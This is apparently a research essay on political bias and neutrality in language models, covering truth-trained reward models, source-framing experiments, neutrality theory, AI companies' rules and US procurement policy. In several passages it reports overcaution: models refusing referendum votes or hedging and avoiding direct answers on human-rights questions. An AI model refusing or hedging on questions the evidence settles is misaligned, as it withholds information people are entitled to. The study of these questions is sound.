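An AI judge then scored how evenly each model had framed the two sides. The leading models scored between 25% and 47%, with higher scores meaning more even treatment. How well these scores measure bias depends on which subjects are paired. If the pair were coal and wind power, an honest critique of coal would have to be harsher, because coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, and the judge might count that as bias. The method works best when there is no reason to expect the evidence on the two subjects to differ.

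### Reward models trained only on truth

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for truth alone produces a political lean. Their models are very small and old by current standards, but the experiment matters because later writers have cited it as evidence that truth leans left.

The researchers trained reward models, which score statements instead of writing them, to give true statements higher scores than false ones. The statements came from four datasets: Wikipedia facts about people, places and things; science questions; questions that tend to draw false answers from models; and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model, on each dataset, which made 12 combinations.

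Next they gave the reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 had written to be similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The researchers checked whether political content or writing style in the training data could explain the lean. They found political content in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. Style could matter if, for example, false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, because a model could then learn to give lower scores to statements containing it. To test this, they trained a very simple model that saw only short runs of words and would pick up such habits too. It showed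 the same lean after training on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the result there, but not on the other three datasets.

For comparison, the researchers tested three ordinary reward models, trained on human preferences, and all three leaned left. They then used regression to estimate how the lean varied by topic. A negative number in the table means higher scores for left-leaning statements.

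| | Ordinary reward models | Truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | −0.516 | −0.050 |
| Climate change | −0.855 | −0.016 |
| Renewable energy | −0.344 | −0.061 |
| Taxation | +0.641 | +0.081 |

The topic figures are departures from the main effect, so the total lean on a topic is the sum of the two. For the ordinary models, the total is −1.371 on climate change, −0.860 on renewable energy and +0.125 on taxation. For the truth-trained models, it is −0.066, −0.111 and +0.031 on the same topics. Both groups therefore leaned left on climate and renewable energy and slightly right on tax. Reward scores have no fixed scale, so comparing topics within a column makes more sense than comparing numbers across columns.

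The climate coefficient is large in the ordinary reward models but close to zero and not statistically significant in the truth-trained ones, so training on truth gave them no special preference for left-leaning statements about climate.

This weakens the claim that facts explain the lean. The cause of warming is the clearest case of a partisan question with a scientific answer, so a model that leaned left because it had learned the truth should lean unusually far left on climate. But the truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, with a total of −0.232, and they leaned right on the death penalty. Scientific facts and Wikipedia entries don't settle either issue. The comparison would be weaker evidence if the climate statements were mostly about policy, because scientific knowledge wouldn't settle those either.

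Fulay and colleagues didn't find the cause of the lean, and they note that their reward models may have learned quirks of the datasets rather than truth. Their experiment shows that a lean can appear without political training examples, but it doesn't show that true beliefs lead to left-wing ones.

### What the training text can explain

Pythia may have leaned left before the truth training began. Its developers first trained it on a collection of text called the Pile, in which Ceron and colleagues found about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Rewarding truth could have strengthened an association already in that text, for instance if careful factual prose and left-leaning positions tended to appear together.

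The evidence for this is weak. Ceron and colleagues tested a larger Pythia model and found no clear stance on four of eight policy issues, partly because many of its answers were unusable. The model even leaned slightly towards restricting migration. Its stances did not match those in the Pile to a statistically significant degree, unlike those of the other models they studied.

Similar text could also explain why models from different developers lean the same way. The text collections that Ceron and colleagues compared came from different developers and barely overlapped, but the stances they contained on the eight issues were almost the same (average correlation 0.96). Classification errors probably don't account for the surplus of left-leaning documents. The classifier was more likely to mislabel a left-leaning document as neutral than to miss a right-leaning one, so the true surplus may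 be larger. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also showed more left-leaning material.

Tracing a model's stance to its training text doesn't show whether the stance is an error. Text about warming may lean left because scientists' findings support the left's position, while text about taxes may lean one way because of who writes on the internet. Adding articles that deny human-caused warming until both sides had equal numbers would make the text more balanced but the model less accurate. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend equal numbers, and they prefer the word "stance" to "bias" because people tend to hear "bias" as something to correct.

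A better test would be to train the same model on different mixtures of text and measure both its lean and its accuracy. If removing left-leaning documents reduced the lean but not the accuracy, those documents would have been adding opinion rather than knowledge. If accuracy fell too, at least part of the lean would have come from correct facts.

### Whether the mistakes favour one side

If a model's political lean came only from getting facts right, we would not expect its mistakes to favour the left. Researchers in South Korea and Hong Kong tested this for economics in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each giving the direction of an effect, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment.

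Without seeing the published results, four language models labelled the direction that a supporter of government intervention would expect for each finding and the direction that a supporter of free markets would expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 of these, the free-market expectation in 371, and neither in the other 178.

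Twenty models then predicted the direction of each effect from a description of the setting. On average, they were right 70% of the time when the result fitted interventionist expectations and 60% of the time when it fitted market expectations. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate on the interventionist findings. The average gap hardly changed when the researchers compared equal numbers of findings of similar difficulty from each side.

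The mistakes also leaned interventionist. More wrong answers matched interventionist expectations than market ones in 15 of the 20 models, and in 18 of them in the matched comparison. The skew in the full set was modest, with the excess of interventionist mistakes equal to about 2% of all mistakes among commercial models and about 7% among open models.

A model could make skewed mistakes because of a political preference, or because it has learned which results economists usually publish. When a model is uncertain, predicting the more common result will make it right more often. The published findings favoured the interventionists by 58% to 42%, and the models' predictions that matched either side split almost identically, 59.5% to 40.5%. A user who asked about one of the exceptions would still get a wrong answer.

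The 58% to 42% split is some evidence that the facts favor left-leaning positions, at least in the economics of government intervention. But economists choose which questions to study, journals choose which results to publish, and the researchers warn that the published record may not be representative. Even if the split is accurate, the interventionists would have been wrong in more than two cases out of five.

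The newest models in the study are better evidence that accuracy doesn't require a lean. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on the contested findings, at about 83% whether the market side or the interventionist side was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the market side was right, by 0.9 and 3.3 points. The skew persists in GPT-5.2, which was 10 points more accurate when the interventionist side was right.

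The researchers could compare the base and finished versions of two Qwen models. The base versions already had gaps of 11.5 and 9.9 points, which later training widened to 16.4 and 20.3, so both the training text and later training seem to contribute. The gap also varied by subject, from 20 points in health care to one point in trade. The researchers didn't report energy separately, so these results can't show whether models misjudge the effects of a carbon tax.

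*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) found a different pattern in questions about German parties that contained false claims. A GPT model rejected false claims about the far-right AfD more firmly than those about other parties, even where it had little relevant knowledge. These rejections were correct, but the model's knowledge can't fully explain them, and a habit of rejecting claims about one party could lead it to reject true ones too. The paper found false beliefs about left-leaning parties but not about the AfD or the centre-right CDU/CSU. A model that leans left can therefore know less about left-wing parties than about right-wing ones.

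### Whether a left lean is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that critics of the lean have misunderstood it. "Aligned" models are those that developers have trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. The argument is roughly this:

1. Developers train models to be harmless and honest.
2. Being harmless, as developers understand it, means avoiding things like hate speech and discrimination, and this reflects values such as fairness and care that matter most to the left.
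3. Being honest means following the best evidence, and rejection of expert findings on climate and vaccines is more common on the far right.
4. So a harmless and honest model must lean left.
5. So people who want to remove the lean are asking for models that are less harmless or less honest.

The premise about honesty is sound for climate science but covers a limited set of questions. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as support and suggests that their models leaned left because acknowledging the scientific consensus on issues like climate fits the liberal position. But the climate coefficient Fulay and colleagues report for their truth-trained models gives that explanation little support.

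The premise about harm has a larger gap. Hagendorff says that conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and tradition, and that developers don't train for those values. If that is the reason for the lean, it results from a choice that developers could make differently. Anthropic's training for Claude already includes respect for traditional values and institutions. Hagendorff would presumably reply that a model trained that way might sometimes be less harmless. Whether it would be depends on what counts as harm, which is part of what the left and right disagree about.

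Avoiding harm doesn't settle most energy questions either. A carbon tax may prevent flooding later but raise a poor family's heating bill now. People who oppose the tax to protect the family and people who support it to prevent the floods are both trying to prevent harm. A model that always sided with the supporters would be putting one harm ahead of another, and calling its answers "harmless" would hide that choice.

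Hagendorff also cites research, including findings that left-led governments tend to reduce inequality and that liberals score higher on some tests of reflective thinking. Even if these findings hold on average, they don't show that the left is right about a particular policy. Reducing inequality also counts in a government's favor mainly among people who already want less inequality.

The inevitability claim also depends on where the lean comes from. Hagendorff says it appears to come from alignment training rather than from internet text. But Ceron and colleagues found similar stances in most of the base models they tested, which had not yet had that training. To the extent that a lean is already in the base model, honesty and harmlessness training didn't create it.

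Results from newer models are hard to reconcile with the claim that models must lean left. Barmettler found that models which sided with the left on a Swiss questionnaire moved to the centre when they voted on real laws, and American readers saw almost no slant in some companies' answers. Hagendorff concedes that many studies of political bias use poor methods, but thinks the agreement among so many studies shows that the lean is real. It probably is real on questionnaires, but a large number of studies with the same weakness can't show that it would appear everywhere else.

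A narrower version of the argument holds despite these objections. A model that gives accurate answers about warming will seem left-leaning to people who reject the science, and developers can't remove that impression without making it less accurate. That doesn't justify a lean on the death penalty or on how to weigh energy bills against emissions.

### When the named author changes the rating

Politics can also distort a model's judgement even if the model favours neither the left nor the right overall. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) compared how four models rated identical statements with and without a stated source. In one case, agreement with a statement supporting independence for Taiwan fell from 85% when no author was given to 0% when the stated author was "a person from China".

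Loi (2026) suggests in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that the model in that case may have been reacting to a mismatch between the author and the opinion, rather than showing a general dislike of Chinese sources. The model had written that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with China's government.

Loi looked for the same reaction in arguments about policy. In an exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument that climate science requires using every zero-carbon technology, including nuclear power. It gave the argument 0.72 out of 1 with no author named, 0.65 when it was attributed to a Swiss Green politician, and 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, an anti-nuclear group. The rating rose to 0.75 with attribution to the think tank Avenir Suisse and 0.78 with attribution to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich.

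These numbers are suggestive at best. The model gave the ratings one after another in a single conversation, so earlier ratings could have influenced later ones. When Loi attached German names to a similar argument, the same model gave it 0.75 every time.

Loi therefore ran a larger study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), registering the methods in advance and collecting the ratings in separate requests. The study used six fixed texts, two with opposing positions on each of three topics: American AI policy, Germany's limit on government debt and Swiss nuclear energy. Loi presented each text under the names of different organisations. Five chat models and a specialised evaluation system produced 2,976 usable ratings.

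Scoring each of two texts under the same two organisations' names separates several possible effects. If a model rated one organisation as more trustworthy overall, that organisation's name would raise both texts' scores by the same amount. A better text would score higher under both names. Neither effect can change the gap between the organisations' scores from one text to the other.

The gap between organisations changed with the argument. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans, but gave a civil-rights argument 0.74 and 0.72 for the same two groups. On Swiss nuclear energy, the gap also changed by more than 0.05 in at least one comparison for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Loi counts the pro-nuclear text attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation among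 the prominent cases. For GPT-4o and the evaluation system, every change was smaller than 0.05.

A mismatch between author and opinion is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't prove it. The organisations also differed in fame and expertise, and the rating gap between two organisations on the same side of the German debt debate also changed from text to text. The study had no version without an author, so it can't show whether one name lowered a rating or the other raised it. It also doesn't show that models treat left-wing organisations worse than right-wing ones.

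*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming a text's source biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than language models'.

### When the source should count

Ignoring the author completely would also be a mistake, as Loi argues. The author doesn't matter when readers can check a claim directly. If an anti-nuclear group calculates a plant's levelized cost from stated assumptions, readers can check the arithmetic without considering who did it. But they can't check most claims this way. When a reactor builder predicts that its next plant will take seven years to build, for example, it is sensible to consider the builder's past delays and its interest in winning the contract.

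An unexpected opinion can make a source more believable. An anti-nuclear group that acknowledges reactors have low emissions may annoy its supporters, so it probably has a good reason for saying so. Claude Sonnet 4 once reasoned this way about a German politician known for strict budgets, raising its rating of an argument for looser debt rules from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to him. In other cases, it lowered a rating because the opinion didn't fit the author. Either response could be reasonable, depending on the circumstances, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them.

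Loi's remedy is to judge separately whether the argument is good, whether the source is reliable on this subject, and whether the source really wrote it. If a case for new reactors is attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, a model might reasonably treat the attribution as doubtful. Its answer should flag that doubt and still rate the argument on its merits.

Attention to sources can also become prejudice, especially if a model relies on stereotypes about what a group believes. Loi acknowledges this danger and asks that expectations rest on a source's documented commitments and record. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested the difference between a person's record and their status. They gave models social media posts that fact-checkers had rated and varied the poster's profile, so that one version might come from a line cook and another from an accountant.

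None of seven commercial models doubted posts more when the poster had a lower-status job. Among six open model families, only one training recipe created such doubt, and the effect was less than one percentage point. But all seven commercial models doubted posts more when the poster's profile showed that fact-checkers had rated two earlier posts false. This is reasonable, because past accuracy is evidence of future accuracy, while a job title usually isn't.

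Party labels are harder to judge. AlDahoul and Zaki cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which assistants on social media rated posts by Republicans as less accurate. The assistants could have been biased, or the posts could have been less accurate, and the ratings alone can't show which. To test for bias, researchers would need to show a model the same post under both party labels. On energy, an assistant can usually avoid the problem by judging a source by its record instead of its politics, for example by comparing an agency's past forecasts of solar costs with the actual costs.

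## Neutrality as taking no side

An assistant that presents values as facts, or selects its facts to suit one party, takes a side even if nobody notices. Neutrality is the obvious remedy, but people mean different things by it. Some want the assistant to decline to answer political questions, while others want it only to withhold its opinion. Neutrality can also mean that the assistant's makers don't intend to favour anyone, or that its answers don't affect what people believe.

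Each meaning of neutrality suits some questions better than others. "Is wind power reliable?" is mainly a question of fact, once people agree on what "reliable" means. The answer to "Should subsidies for wind end?" also depends on how much weight a person gives to taxes, emissions and local scenery.

### Four meanings, two questions

Engineers can measure how often turbines break down and how far a region's wind output falls in calm weather. An assistant that declines to discuss whether wind power is reliable withholds information the user could have checked. Declining makes more sense when a user demands a verdict on subsidies. The Swiss referendum test similarly demanded votes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time. But an assistant that avoids the whole subject of subsidies also withholds what they cost and what they have achieved. Current models seldom refuse to help with political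 arguments and analysis. In a 2025 comparison by Anthropic, refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

An assistant can be informative without giving its own opinion. For example, it can explain what wind subsidies pay for and why people disagree about them without recommending for or against them. The reliability of wind power, however, is mostly a factual question. A modern turbine is in working order well over 90% of the time, but American onshore wind farms produce only about a third of what they would at full power, because the wind varies. An assistant that replied "I don't take a position on that" would make these measurements look like a matter of opinion. An assistant can also favor one side without stating a view, for instance by listing four drawbacks of wind subsidies and only one benefit.

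Neutrality of intention concerns the reasons behind an answer. Philosophers disagree about whether a model has intentions, but the people who write its rules and choose its training examples do have them. They are neutral in this sense if they would treat a fact the same way whichever side it helped. For example, they might want the assistant to mention weeks with little wind because grid planners need to know about them, not because mentioning them weakens the case for wind power. Even if their intentions are neutral, the model can still favor one side because of its raters' preferences or its training text.

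Almost no informative answer about reliability leaves users' beliefs unchanged. Someone who thinks turbines are usually broken will change his mind, and so will someone who thinks they run at full power all year. An answer about subsidies can change beliefs without recommending anything, if a reader learns that the subsidies cost more than she had assumed.

### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long debated a similar distinction, mostly when asking whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Suppose a government buys electricity by auction, always from the cheapest bidder, and wind farms win every contract. The rule is neutral in its aim, because nobody wrote it to help wind, but not in its effect, because wind farms expand while their rivals close. To equalize the effects, the government would have to handicap the cheapest bidder.

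John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), considered the idea that a state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine" (a person's overall view of what is good and right). He accepted neutrality of aim in roughly this sense but gave up on neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any set of institutions will help some ways of life gain followers and cause others to lose them. Charles Larmore, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), defined neutrality by how officials justify a decision. They must not defend it by claiming that one idea of the good life is better than another, but the results may still favour some of those ideas.

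Joseph Raz paid more attention to effects. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes being neutral between two parties as helping or hindering them equally, and says neutrality "can be a matter of degree". He thought governments should promote good ways of living, so he was analysing neutrality more than recommending it.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote principles from Rawls and Raz and argue that they also apply to companies that develop AI. The comparison between states and these companies has limits. Rawls's state would still decide whether to subsidise wind power, though not with the aim of promoting one way of life. People usually want an assistant to stay out of the policy dispute itself, which is a stricter demand. But a state can force everyone to pay for its decision, while a user who dislikes an assistant's answers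 can switch to another.

An assistant's makers can at least follow the rule that it should aim to be neutral. They can choose facts by relevance and strength of evidence, and accept that the answer will sometimes help one side more than the other.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons, some philosophical and some technical, why no AI system can fully achieve it:

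1. Every answer takes some position. Even a moderate answer does, because moderate views are themselves a political position.
2. The idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks equally highly.
3. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can be sure of its author's intentions.
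5. Models learn from text and ratings that reflect people's biases. They also choose words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

An assistant that says nothing about wind subsidies does nothing to challenge the policy already in place, whether the country still pays for new wind farms or is ending its support. In the United States, Congress voted in July 2025 to phase out the main federal tax credits for new wind farms, so silence there leaves the phase-out unchallenged.

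These reasons are a strong case against neutrality of effect but a weaker one against the other meanings of neutrality. An answer can describe the range of views on subsidies without recommending the moderate one. Neutrality could be possible even if it is hard to confirm, and researchers can check part of it by swapping the sides in a request and comparing the answers. An assistant can also decline to give its opinion. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification, which is close to Larmore's idea, may be possible if people accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

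Fisher and colleagues follow Raz in concluding that developers should try to approximate neutrality, since it comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to do so. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems on the market. The wind examples are invented.

| Approximation | What it could mean for "Should subsidies for wind end?" | Main drawback |
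|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer. | Users may not get information they need. |
| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the current subsidy. | The fact can look like an endorsement of the current level. |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable views. | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may look as good as strong ones. |
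| Output transparency | It takes a view and labels the answer as biased. | A labelled bias can still influence people. |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone alike, whatever it knows about them. | It can't tailor the answer to the user. |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches each user's own leaning. | It may reinforce what users already believe. |
| System transparency | Its developer publishes the model's measured leanings. | The leanings remain. |
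| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among assistants with different leanings. | Contradictory answers may confuse them, and some systems may spread misinformation. |

A developer can't adopt all of these at once, because uniform neutrality requires the same answer for everyone, while reflective neutrality requires different answers for people who disagree. Reflective neutrality also works poorly for factual questions. An assistant that told supporters of wind that turbines rarely fail and opponents that they often do would be misinforming one group or the other. Most people would call that sycophancy, even if the assistant treated both camps the same way.

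Fisher and colleagues also sketch a decision tree for choosing among the techniques. They find it easy to apply to "Where can I vote?" but hard to apply to "Is climate change caused by human activity?", partly because people can interpret the tree's questions differently. The climate question is difficult mainly when a scheme starts from how political the subject is. If the first step were to check whether the evidence settles the question, the assistant would answer it directly.

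In a trial of four models, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took a side without labelling it on about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was often more cautious than the researchers wanted, which suggests that a model can be neutral where it shouldn't be. They expected direct answers on universal human rights, but Claude offered several perspectives on 69% of those questions and avoided another 17%. All four models are now old, and GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own. Two people checked a small sample, with an agreement rate of 75%.

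### The cost of changing nobody's mind

An assistant that left users' political opinions unchanged, as some people would like, would have to hide the facts that matter most. A fact is relevant to a decision if learning it could reasonably change what someone decides, and the more relevant it is, the more minds it is likely to change. An assistant that had to avoid changing minds could safely mention the colour of wind turbines, but not how much power they produce in winter. This would do little to respect users' independence, because they would decide about subsidies knowing less than they could have known.

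A more workable standard comes from probability theory. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her region's turbines are out of order more than a tenth of the time. She asks an assistant to look up an inspection survey, knowing that such surveys are right 90% of the time. If the survey finds frequent breakdowns, her estimate should rise to 90%. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to 10%. Before she hears the result, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the two estimates average 50%, where she started. An honest report will change her mind, but she can't predict in which direction. If the assistant mentioned surveys only when they were good news for wind, and she didn't realise it, its reports could only make her more favourable to wind.

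Under this standard, an assistant may change people's minds, but the direction should depend on the evidence and not on which party benefits. Someone who already knows the evidence can often predict the direction. For example, accurate answers about global warming will mostly move people towards accepting that humans are causing it, but only because many start out underestimating the human role.

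Effects on public opinion still deserve attention because of scale. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, cite experiments in which conversations with a model changed political attitudes even when nobody was trying to persuade. If hundreds of millions of people consult the same few assistants, slightly uneven emphasis could shift public opinion more than any newspaper does. That is a good reason to test assistants for uneven emphasis and to want more than one of them, but not a reason to withhold the breakdown rate.

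### How AI companies wrote neutrality into rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells the assistant to have no agenda of its own. Its examples of steering a user include "concealment of relevant facts" and refusing to engage with controversial topics. It says that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda" because it endorses the status quo. It also treats deliberately withholding information as lying by omission if the information would materially change what the user understands to be true.

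OpenAI says the assistant should by default present information clearly, "focusing on factual accuracy and reliability". On factual questions, it should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". On moral questions, it should generally describe the context and the competing views without taking a stance. But it should plainly condemn violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery. OpenAI's sample answer on raising taxes on the wealthy gives arguments for and against and makes no recommendation. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality", and says the assistant should just answer yes if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

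These rules suit the two wind questions fairly well. An assistant would report the evidence on reliability and give each side's case on subsidies. The rules are less clear about a question that contains both kinds of issue. OpenAI wants attention to be proportionate to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support", but a widely accepted view can have little evidence behind it. If half the public believed that turbines use more energy than they ever produce, an assistant that went by acceptance would give that belief half the answer, while one that went by evidence would correct it in one line.

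The rules are also only defaults. A developer can instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI admits that the person using the product may not know. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced additional principles for users under 18. In March 2026 OpenAI described truthfulness as a default too, which a user who prefers "a different factual stance" can override by asking openly.

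Anthropic puts more weight on withholding opinions. One trait it has used to train Claude, on controversial subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration, includes the sentence "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Anthropic also asks Claude to "maintain factual accuracy and comprehensiveness when asked about any topic".

Some of Anthropic's traits come close to neutrality of effect. One rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", where "unduly" leaves room for the ordinary influence of good information. Another describes the model's role as "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". The model cannot follow this literally with a user who believes something false, because correct information would challenge that belief.

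The trait of answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal has a similar problem. Pew found that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans accept the finding that warming has a human cause, so in a room with equal numbers of each, 78% of the people who accept it would be Democrats. A model that stated the finding would give listeners a clue to a political identity, and it could avoid this only by leaving the finding out. Anthropic's rule on accuracy should take priority here, but the published list doesn't rank the two.

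### The US government's neutrality rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or conflicting. The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers unless users ask for those judgements or can easily see them.

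The word "deliberately" makes this largely a rule about aims. A developer whose model leaned left because of its training text would not obviously be breaking it. The order's own wording isn't even-handed, since it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and names no dogma of the right. The order doesn't say how to treat climate science, but the AI Action Plan that the White House published the same day recommended removing references to climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A supplier could reasonably wonder whether the administration would see a plain statement about warming as truth-seeking or as ideology.

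The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, later turned the principles into purchasing guidance. At the start of August 2026, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, was still trying to write the principles into contracts, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the New York Post. The agency's draft terms would require suppliers to show that their systems complied and to let the government test them. Suppliers that failed could lose their contracts.

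The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft unworkable. It argued that the standards were vague and that perfect accuracy was impossible, because language models generate probable answers rather than calculate correct ones. It wanted the agency to require commercially reasonable efforts instead. This is a fair objection to requiring perfection, but a contract could set a maximum error rate on a published list of factual questions. Ideological neutrality would be much harder to specify, because Republicans and Democrats might not accept the same test.

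In October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own guidance on applying the two principles, in a memo to acquisition leaders from the official who directs defence pricing and contracting policy (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The federal rules therefore already affect what agencies buy. They don't govern what an assistant tells the public, but a company that tunes one model for both markets may change its public answers too.

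Enforcement could depend on who judges neutrality. 商傳媒 reported that President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its systems. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. The dispute was over military use of the models, not slanted answers, so officials can apply a political label to a company for reasons unrelated to its models' neutrality.

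### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts for its October 2025 evaluation, which checked its models against its rules. The prompts covered 100 topics, including energy independence, with five versions of each question: strongly worded liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and strongly worded conservative. In an invented example about wind power, the strongly worded liberal version might be "Why do we let oil companies kill wind power and cook the planet?" and the strongly worded conservative version might be "Why are we wrecking the countryside for windmills that never work?"

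OpenAI looked for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the slant in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate good practice didn't score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased any one model is.

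The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but moderately biased on charged ones. The most common problems were giving personal opinions, covering the issue one-sidedly and amplifying the user's slant. Refusals were rare. Charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than charged conservative prompts did.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that models moved much further when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, because the two studies measured different things. Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far answers moved from the model's default, while OpenAI measured how far they ended up from an ideal of objectivity. If a model starts a little to the left, a small push to the left can leave it further from the centre than a larger push to the right. OpenAI also hasn't shown that its liberal and conservative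 prompts were equally charged, so the liberal ones may have been more heated.

OpenAI applied the same method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than one response in 10,000 showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of political answers could show signs of bias. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources could introduce a slant.

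### What readers on both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for not rigorously defining terms such as "neutral" and "bias", keeping details of the methods secret, and not asking people what they think of the answers. They propose to define neutrality by approval. For any question, some answers can't be changed to gain approval from one side without losing it from the other. They would call neutral the answer in that group with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

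In the study, 7,434 Americans gave their own positions on some of 20 divisive issues and rated answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. Ratings ran from 0 for strong disapproval to 1 for strong approval. The table shows the average rating for each model's default responses, the ones it gives without being told which perspective to use.

| Model | Approval on the liberal side | Approval on the conservative side |
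|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Only Grok pleased both sides about equally, partly because liberals liked its answers less than those of the other models. This balance is an average across issues with large differences, as liberals preferred its answers on abortion and conservatives preferred its answers on deportation. Answers to charged questions earned significantly lower approval than answers to neutral questions on the same issues.

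Approval is a sensible measure for the questions Stray and colleagues chose, which depend on values. They give "do you favor carbon taxes?" as an example of a suitable question and "is climate change occurring?" as an unsuitable one. They suspect that having to satisfy both sides would also encourage accuracy on factual disputes, but they haven't tested this. An answer about whether wind power is reliable could win equal approval by being vague about weeks with little wind, while a frank answer could annoy one side by being accurate.

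## Balance between the sides

An answer to "Should carbon be taxed?" can be balanced in several senses. It can give supporters and opponents the same number of words, argue both cases equally well, give each claim the weight its evidence deserves, or win equal approval from the two sides. One answer to a question about values can often do all of these, but no answer to "Are humans warming the climate?" can, because nearly all the evidence is on one side.

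Equal space is the easiest kind of balance to check, but it can be unfair even on a question about values. Boykoff and Boykoff observed in *Balance as bias* (2004) that a new or complex idea takes longer to explain than a familiar one. An opponent of a carbon tax can say "it will raise your bills" in five words, but a supporter needs a paragraph to explain that the government could return the money and that many poorer households would then receive more than they paid.

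### False balance in climate news

False balance means giving two sides equal standing when their evidence is unequal. The classic study of it examined American newspapers, whose reporters traditionally covered a dispute by quoting both sides. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff took a random sample of 636 news stories about global warming, published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading papers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They could classify how the reporter had treated the human contribution to warming in 340 of those stories.

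About 53% of these stories gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between those that presented only the human contribution and those that stressed doubts about it. In every year from 1990 on, the newspapers gave the two views equal attention significantly more often than scientific opinion justified.

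Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research suggesting that reporters on a deadline present both sides instead of checking claims, because they lack the time and expertise to work out who is right. The paper doesn't accuse the reporters of partisanship. Preference training can also teach an assistant to present both sides instead of checking, if raters' liking for lists of perspectives carries over to settled questions.

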